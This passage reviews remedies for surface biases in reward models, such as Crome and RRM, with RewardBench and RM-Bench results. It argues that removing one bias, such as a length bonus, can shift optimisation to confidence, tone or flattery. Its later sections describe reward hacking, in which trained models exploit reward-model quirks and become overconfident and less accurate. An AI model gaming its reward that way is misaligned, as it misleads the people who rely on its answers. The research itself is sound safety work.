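The borrowed answers can't remove a bonus that depends on relevance, though. If raters like bold text, the labels on the original pairs will still favour it in answers that fit the prompt. A reward model could match both those labels and the ties by giving the bonus only to relevant answers. The later method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also assumes that surface features are independent of the prompt. Lists don't fit that assumption well, because they suit instructions better than letters of condolence.

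*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that requires a list of what makes an answer good instead of a list of surface features. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. For example, it might delete the rinsing step from a numbered list and leave the rest unchanged. The original and edited lists form a counterfactual pair in which the better answer is known, and the reward model can't use formatting to identify it.

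Crome then places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them as ties, as RRM does. It keeps only those new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. The full loss is

L = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

The first sum covers the original pairs and the rewritten ones. The second covers the ties and is lowest when both answers get the same score. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B.

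| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes almost entirely from safety. It did worse than RRM in both chat categories, where one might expect presentation to matter most.

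Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. In a version of the experiment where a smaller model wrote the rewrites, accuracy on the altered examples was 60.0% for the ordinary reward model, 64.7% for RRM and 67.9% for Crome. All three scored 17 to 21 points higher on the unaltered examples, so even the most robust one depended heavily on wording. The original labels were GPT-4's judgements from UltraFeedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well Crome removes biases that come from people.

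### Does accuracy improve on pairs with known answers?

A remedy should help a reward model recognise correct answers even when they look worse than incorrect ones. RM-Bench tests this with questions about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles: short and plain, longer, and longer with Markdown. In the Easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard pairs the incorrect one does. *Patterning in Practice* explains that a reward model that scores answers on their substance should do well on both, while one that relies on style does well only on the Easy pairs.

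Removing a bias should therefore lower accuracy on the Easy pairs. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 point higher on average when the styles are equal, and this gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if the reward model also adds or subtracts points for the more elaborate style.

| Points for elaborate style | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
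| +0.8 | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| −0.8 | 58% | 96% | 77% |

A model that favours style gets some Easy pairs right only because the better response is also the more stylish one, and correcting the bias can make it get those pairs wrong. If the correction goes too far, accuracy on the Hard pairs keeps rising while the average falls, so a gain on Hard pairs alone doesn't show that a method works.

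*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods, including locally weighted regression on length, consistently did better on Hard pairs but worse on Easy ones. Its own method intervenes while the reward model scores an answer. On RewardBench, this method kept overall accuracy steady and did better on pairs where length or exclamation marks didn't help identify the right answer. For a bias concerning paragraphs, it did worse on the corresponding pairs.

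*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also aimed to remove length bias. Its strongest setting had the highest overall RM-Bench score in the comparison, 70.2%, but did worse on Easy pairs than its weaker settings. By the reasoning above, that is a good result because the average rose, although the model still gets nearly three in ten pairs wrong.

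### Does the bias move somewhere else?

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show what a language model will write after training against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model.

Correcting for one surface feature can shift optimisation to another. Suppose a best-of-n system has two equally good descaling answers, a cautious list that gets 0.5 points for its format and a firm paragraph that gets 0.3 for its tone. The system picks the list. If a developer removes the bonus for lists, the system picks the paragraph because of its tone, and a check that counts only lists will miss this bias.

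Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a recent reward model and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
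| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

A penalty meant to shorten answers did so, but the model also became more confident and less factually accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Runs without the penalty stayed at the original model's level on confidence and factual accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

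It is less clear how the penalty did this. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation shifted from length to confidence, since reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. But a per-token penalty also directly rewards dropping "I think", and a shorter answer gives the model fewer tokens to work out a fact before stating it.

Penalising length could also shift the bias towards flattery. Eight models wrote more than 14,000 replies to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. However, the Llama model showed no significant increase in sycophancy.

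The same paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Whether the bias is removed or shifted also depends on which answers the main model tends to write, and the fixed set may not include them. The paper recommends optimising at least two different models against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers as well as correctness. These tests can't detect a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

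Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published remedies and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of shifting it to another surface feature. For five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others improved quality after optimisation, but their papers didn't report what happened to other surface features. The remaining 13 were not tested for quality after optimisation.

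Better training data may not prevent the shift either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collected the exploits a model discovered during training and used them to retrain the reward model. Each new preference pair contained two answers to the same prompt, a high-scoring one with no known exploits and another that used at least one. When a model was trained with the retrained reward model, its results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Most of the exploits it found were new. The paper therefore recommends searching for exploits during training and penalising them as they appear.
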